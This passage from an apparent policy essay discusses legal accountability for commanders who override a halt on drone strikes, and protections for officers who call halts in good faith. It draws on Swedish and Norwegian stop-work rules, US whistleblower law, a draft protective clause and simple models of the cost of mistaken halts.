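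If the colonel resumed the attack and killed patients, he could face more serious charges. Wilful dereliction that causes a death carries up to two years in confinement, and an unlawful killing through culpable negligence can be involuntary manslaughter. If he knew the building was a working hospital and that deaths were probable, he could be guilty of murder whether or not anyone had called a halt.

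A commander's breach of the halt rule should count against him even if the building he attacked turns out to be a barracks rather than a hospital. He took the same risk of killing patients in either case, and other commanders would otherwise learn that they could break a halt and escape sanction if they were lucky. The outcome should matter only for offences that depend on it, such as homicide.

Some superiors will obstruct a halt without openly defying it. A division commander might leave a captain's request to confirm a halt unread, or a brigade commander might switch off the radio relay so that no confirmation arrives. The halt rule should require a duty officer to answer each request, so that failing to answer could be dereliction. An officer who was asleep between shifts, or whose link the enemy had jammed, would not be at fault. Switching off the relay should be a separate offence only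 when it is done to defeat a halt, since a commander may have good reasons to shut a radio down.

Officers also need a reason to prefer an honest answer to silence. A colonel who expects blame for wrongly refusing or confirming a halt, but not for missing a call, will miss the call. An officer who refuses honestly and gives reasons should therefore not be punished, even if the refusal proves wrong, but one who deliberately stays silent should at least lose the authority to rule on halts.

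The army can take that authority away much sooner than it can complete a trial. In deciding whether to do so, it could adopt the burden of proof from the Windstream case. If the saved records are missing and the colonel controlled them, he would have to show that he did not remove them. A criminal court could not shift the burden in that way.

The colonel's superior should not decide whether to prosecute him if that superior approved the same target list. The case should go to a prosecutor outside the operation. This would still do little to deter a president who ordered the attack and could pardon the officers who carried it out.

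## Protection for officials who halt in good faith

To call a halt on an honest doubt, a captain needs to know in advance what could happen to her if she is wrong. A review that clears her a month later comes too late to help her decide. A court-martial would be the worst outcome but is also the least likely. She may also fear that bereaved families will sue her, that her brigade commander will give her a poor evaluation, or that a promotion board will pass her over two years later without mentioning the halt.

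| What she fears | Who could do it | What would protect her |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | A commander or prosecutor | A rule that an honest halt is not an offence, and a deadline for charges |
| A lawsuit | Injured soldiers or bereaved families | Immunity from damages |
| A bad evaluation | The officers whose attack she stopped | A ban on their evaluating her |
| A lost promotion | A board comparing many officers | An outside check on how callers fare |

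American law already gives an official who orders a halt in good faith most of the protection she needs against lawsuits, but protecting her career is much harder. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the government generally replaces a federal employee as the defendant when someone sues the employee for negligence on the job. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), soldiers and their families have generally been unable to sue the government over injuries that arise from military service.

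### The Swedish power to stop dangerous work

The closest legal model is *The Swedish Work Environment Act* (1977), which requires a safety representative at every workplace with at least five regular employees. The local union appoints the representative or, failing that, the staff do. Chapter 6, section 7 lets the representative stop work that puts an employee's life or health in immediate and serious danger, if the employer does not fix the danger immediately when asked. The representative can also stop an employee from working alone when safety requires it, and stop work that violates an official ban.

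According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, an employer who accepts a safety representative's stop fixes the problem, and work resumes when the representative agrees that it is safe. Nobody has to inform the authority. An employer who disagrees calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority then either bans the work or lets the employer resume it immediately. Either side can appeal the decision to a court within three weeks.

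The representative is not liable for any loss the stop causes. The Act's wording makes no exception for carelessness or bad faith, although a court might decide that an invented danger falls outside the section. The employer may not obstruct representatives or give them worse working conditions because of their role. When the appointment ends, they are entitled to the conditions they would have had without it. An employer who breaks these rules owes damages, which can cover more than financial loss. The representative normally has four months to give notice of a claim and eight months to sue.

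*Skyddsombudets rättigheter*, a guide from the Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO), adds that representatives are not liable for failing to stop dangerous work either. Only the people who appointed a representative can remove her, according to the commentary in Legislationline's *Swedish Work Environment Act* (1977), an edition of the law as it stood in 2005.

The representative's colleagues may still lose wages for the idle time after a bad stop. Sweden's Labour Court has ruled that they keep those wages if the stop was defensible in the situation at that moment. The rule gives the representative a reason to be careful without threatening her personally, but an army should not copy it. Drone operators who lost pay whenever a captain made a mistake would soon press her not to call halts.

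### Where the Swedish model fails for an army

Most of the Swedish protections would suit the captain. Her commander could not take away her power to halt or give her a worse evaluation for using it, and she would owe no damages if a rocket battery escaped. But the duty to approach the employer first suits her poorly, because her commander approved the list and might respond by bringing the attack forward. The rule should let her skip that step when the person she would have to approach is the one who gave the order.

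The Swedish model also depends on an inspectorate that does not work for the employer and can take a day to arrive. The captain's drones can circle for only 90 minutes, and the officers who rule on her halt belong to the same army as the commander. The Swedish power is meant to protect workers from dangers in their own work, not outsiders such as patients in an enemy hospital.

Sweden limits safety representatives' power to stop work in its armed forces. According to Legislationline, the Act applied to the armed forces in normal peacetime conditions, except that safety representatives had no right to interrupt military exercises. The current Act still lets the government make special rules for "total defence", meaning combined military and civil defence. It treats conscripts as employees for several chapters, but not for the one that contains the power to stop work. The Swedish Armed Forces'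 work-safety handbook applies at basic readiness, and its use in war is still being worked out.

### How often Swedish representatives stop work

The annual report for 2025 from Arbetsmiljöverket, as the Swedish authority calls itself, counts the stops that employers asked it to rule on.

| Year | Disputed stops | Inspections that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
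| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

In 2021, 30 of the disputes concerned the coronavirus. In 2025, most disputes came from health and social care, schools and transport, and the most common grounds were threats, violence and the indoor environment.

The report does not give the share of stops that the authority upheld, and such a figure would be hard to interpret. The authority often gets the two sides to agree before it has to decide, and stops that the employer accepts don't have to go to it at all. Even if it upheld only a third of the cases it decided, most stops could still have been justified.

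The number of disputes is more informative. Swedish unions had about 96,000 safety representatives in 2023, according to Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report on recruiting more of them. About 97 stops are disputed each year, or roughly one for every thousand representatives. The earlier calculations assumed that each military caller makes a mistaken call once every three years. Even if employers accepted ten stops for every one they disputed, each Swedish representative would stop work only about one-thirtieth as often.

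This is some evidence that freedom from liability does not lead to a large number of stops, but representatives may also hold back out of fear. The recruitment report drew on focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Participants from LO described a fear of falling out with managers and colleagues, and of getting a reputation for being troublesome that could put an insecure job at risk. The organisations chose the participants, and the discussions were about why people avoid the role, not about particular stops. Still, the fear persists even though the country's law has long forbidden employers to disadvantage representatives.

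### Refusing work and stopping it

Section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act gives safety representatives a similar power. A representative may stop work if she considers employees' lives or health to be in immediate danger and sees no other way to avert it. She may stop only as much work as she considers necessary. The stop lasts until the labour inspectorate decides, and she is not liable for the employer's losses. Under such a rule, the captain would judge for herself whether a halt was justified and how far it should extend, but she could not ground the whole force if she believed that blocking two targets was enough.

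American workers in private companies have a narrower right. *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) concerned two maintenance workers at an Ohio factory who refused to go out on a wire-mesh screen about twenty feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death twelve days earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift, and they received written reprimands.

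The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Labor Department regulation that protected such refusals. To be protected, the worker must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position must see a real danger of death or serious injury, with too little time for an official inspection. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to remove the danger. The Court noted that the regulation did not let workers clear other people out of a dangerous place. It also warned that a worker who relied on the regulation risked dismissal if a court later found the refusal unreasonable.

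The Department of Energy goes further for its contractors, including those who work on nuclear weapons. Its rule, 10 CFR 851.20, lets workers decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious harm and that normal reporting would take too long. Workers may also stop work when they discover that employees face imminent danger or another serious hazard. They must use this power in a "justifiable and responsible manner", and the employer may not retaliate.

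### Honest belief or reasonable belief

None of these rules would cover the captain, because the people in danger are not workers, but the rules' tests of good faith are still useful. The next table applies those tests to three versions of her halt, treating a threat to patients as a threat to employees. In each version, the building turns out not to be a hospital.

| Rule | She used the current map, which was wrong | She used last month's map with the current one open | She knew the building was empty |
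|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, on damages | Probably protected | Unclear | Unclear |
| Norway | Protected | Probably protected | Not protected |
| *Whirlpool* | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Department of Energy | Protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |

The captain with the old map passes the honesty test because she believed that she was saving a hospital, but she fails the reasonableness test because a reasonable officer would have looked at the other screen. Requiring a reasonable belief gives callers a reason to check their information. It also lets reviewers who have never worked a night shift decide what was reasonable, and a cautious captain may stay silent because she cannot predict their answer. An honesty test is easier for her to rely on, since she knows what she believes, but it also protects a stubborn officer who honestly believes something absurd.

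An army can use both tests by attaching different consequences to each. An honest belief should be enough to protect the captain's career and, unless she skipped a required check, to keep her out of prison. To avoid the milder consequences of carelessness, her belief should have to be reasonable. The captain with the old map, for example, would spend a day learning to use the display.

### Why whistleblower law is not enough

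The Military Whistleblower Protection Act, 10 U.S.C. 1034, bars anyone from taking an unfavourable personnel action against a service member, or withholding a favourable one, in reprisal for certain communications. It protects lawful communications with members of Congress and inspectors general. It also protects reports to anyone in the chain of command, among others, if the service member reasonably believes the reports show a violation of law, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

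The captain's request for confirmation probably qualifies, because she sends it to division headquarters, which is in her chain of command, and reports that the brigade may be about to bomb a hospital. The halt order is harder to classify. It is a message, but she sends it to stop the drones, not to report anything. A commander could write that she "showed poor judgement in interrupting operations" and insist that he did not object to her report. Investigators would then have to decide whether he was punishing her for halting the drones or for what she reported.

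An infantry officer who halts drones that have turned towards his own men may have even less protection. The malfunction he reports may not break any law, and it is unclear whether a danger to soldiers in combat counts as a danger to public safety.

The captain could improve her position by putting the halt and the suspected violation in one signed message, so that it is harder to punish one without the other. It would be safer for Congress to add calling an authorised halt to the list of things the Act protects. Since 2017, Congress has protected civilian federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation.

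The protection must also work quickly. GAO found in 2015 that military reprisal investigations took 526 days on average, almost three times the Pentagon's own limit of 180. A promotion board could pass over the captain long before investigators ruled on her complaint. If they later upheld it, a new board should reconsider her as if the tainted evaluation had never existed.

### What reprisal figures can show

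The Pentagon's Inspector General counts the reprisal complaints it receives and how many it substantiates, meaning it finds enough evidence that reprisal occurred. It substantiates a small share, which people can cite to argue either that reprisals are rare or that they are common.

If investigators substantiate 10 per cent of 100 complaints, it could mean that only 10 complainants suffered reprisals and the investigators identified them all, or that 40 did and the investigators could prove only a quarter of the cases. The figures also leave out officers who never complained of reprisals and those who stayed silent about a fault in the first place. A rise in complaints could mean more reprisals or more trust in the Inspector General.

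Comparing callers as a group with similar officers would be a more useful way to detect lost promotions. Suppose that 70 per cent of captains normally reach the next rank, but only 55 of 100 who called a halt do. Chance alone would usually move the number by only four or five from the expected 70, so a gap of 15 is strong evidence that something is wrong, even if nobody can prove a single case. With ten callers, one or two missing promotions would mean little. The comparison must also allow for differences in performance and speciality, since legal advisers may have different prospects from infantry officers whether or not they call halts.

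### A draft protective clause

A clause that answers the captain's fears could have six provisions:

1. A caller has acted in good faith unless the accuser proves that she knew the grounds were false or used the halt for a purpose the rule forbids.
2. No criminal charge, disciplinary penalty or claim for damages may rest on a good-faith halt. The only exception is dereliction, if the caller had time for a check that the rule required and skipped it.
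3. Nobody whose order the halt stopped may evaluate the caller or help decide her promotion for the next two years.
4. A superior who lowers her rating, moves her against her wishes or blocks her promotion during those two years must prove that he would have done so without the halt.
5. Prosecutors must bring any charge within a year of the halt, or within a year of discovering evidence that the caller concealed.
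6. The same protection covers anyone who passes on or obeys the halt.

The first provision matters because abuse is probably rare. Suppose that 2 of 100 mistaken halts are abusive, and that reviewers condemn 90 per cent of the abusive callers and 5 per cent of the honest ones. They would condemn about seven callers, five of them honest. If requiring stronger proof cut those rates to 60 per cent and 0.5 per cent, less than a third of the condemned callers would be honest. The army would miss more abusers, but it could still take away their authority to call halts if they kept making mistakes.

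The fourth provision puts the burden of proof on the superior because he knows why he lowered the rating, while the captain can only guess. Federal civilian employees already have a rule of this kind. If whistleblowing contributed to a decision against them, the agency must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. A disadvantage of barring the brigade commander from evaluating the captain is that he may know her work best. He could still give an outside evaluator facts about the rest of her work, which she could see and answer.

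The time limit on charges would change the law considerably. Under Article 43 of the military code, prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, but there is no limit for offences punishable by death. These include causing a false alarm before the enemy, so prosecutors could charge the captain over a mistaken halt at any point in the rest of her career. The army could adopt the rules on evaluations itself, but a Pentagon regulation cannot shorten a period that Congress has set, so the limits on charges would need a new law to be secure.

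The last provision protects the drone operators. An operator who receives a halt cannot tell whether the captain is honest, and he should not have to find out before obeying. If he could be punished for obeying an abusive halt, he would have a reason to question every genuine one, and the drones would keep flying while he did.

### Whether immunity makes callers careless

An officer with little to lose from a mistaken halt may call one whenever something looks odd. The usual reply is that the window already limits the damage, and in the earlier model it does. Twenty callers cause about seven mistaken halts a year, each idling the force for 15 minutes on average. If the protective clause doubled the number of mistaken halts, the force would lose less than two extra hours a year. One additional warranted halt every six years would make up for that loss.

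The model also shows how much carelessness is tolerable under the rule. It assumes nine mistaken halts for every warranted one. With a 36-minute window, the power does more good than harm until that ratio reaches about 47 to one, roughly five times the assumed level.

That margin nearly disappears if senior officers confirm too readily, because the window does not limit a confirmed halt. Suppose that reviewers wrongly confirm one in five of the mistaken halts they answer, and that each wrong confirmation idles the force for another five hours. The average mistaken halt then does about four times as much harm, and an increase of only a quarter in the number of mistaken halts would be too much. Frequent careless halts could also make reviewers answer more slowly or refuse more readily, which would hurt the captain when her halt is justified. An army that protects its callers should therefore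 watch the reviewers at least as closely as the callers, and set an end date for every confirmed halt.

Keeping a halt short does little to limit the harm if the halt sends drones home or interrupts defensive fire. Threatening to punish careless officers would be a poor safeguard, because an officer may not realise what her order covers. It is better to design the halt so that it cannot switch off defensive fire.
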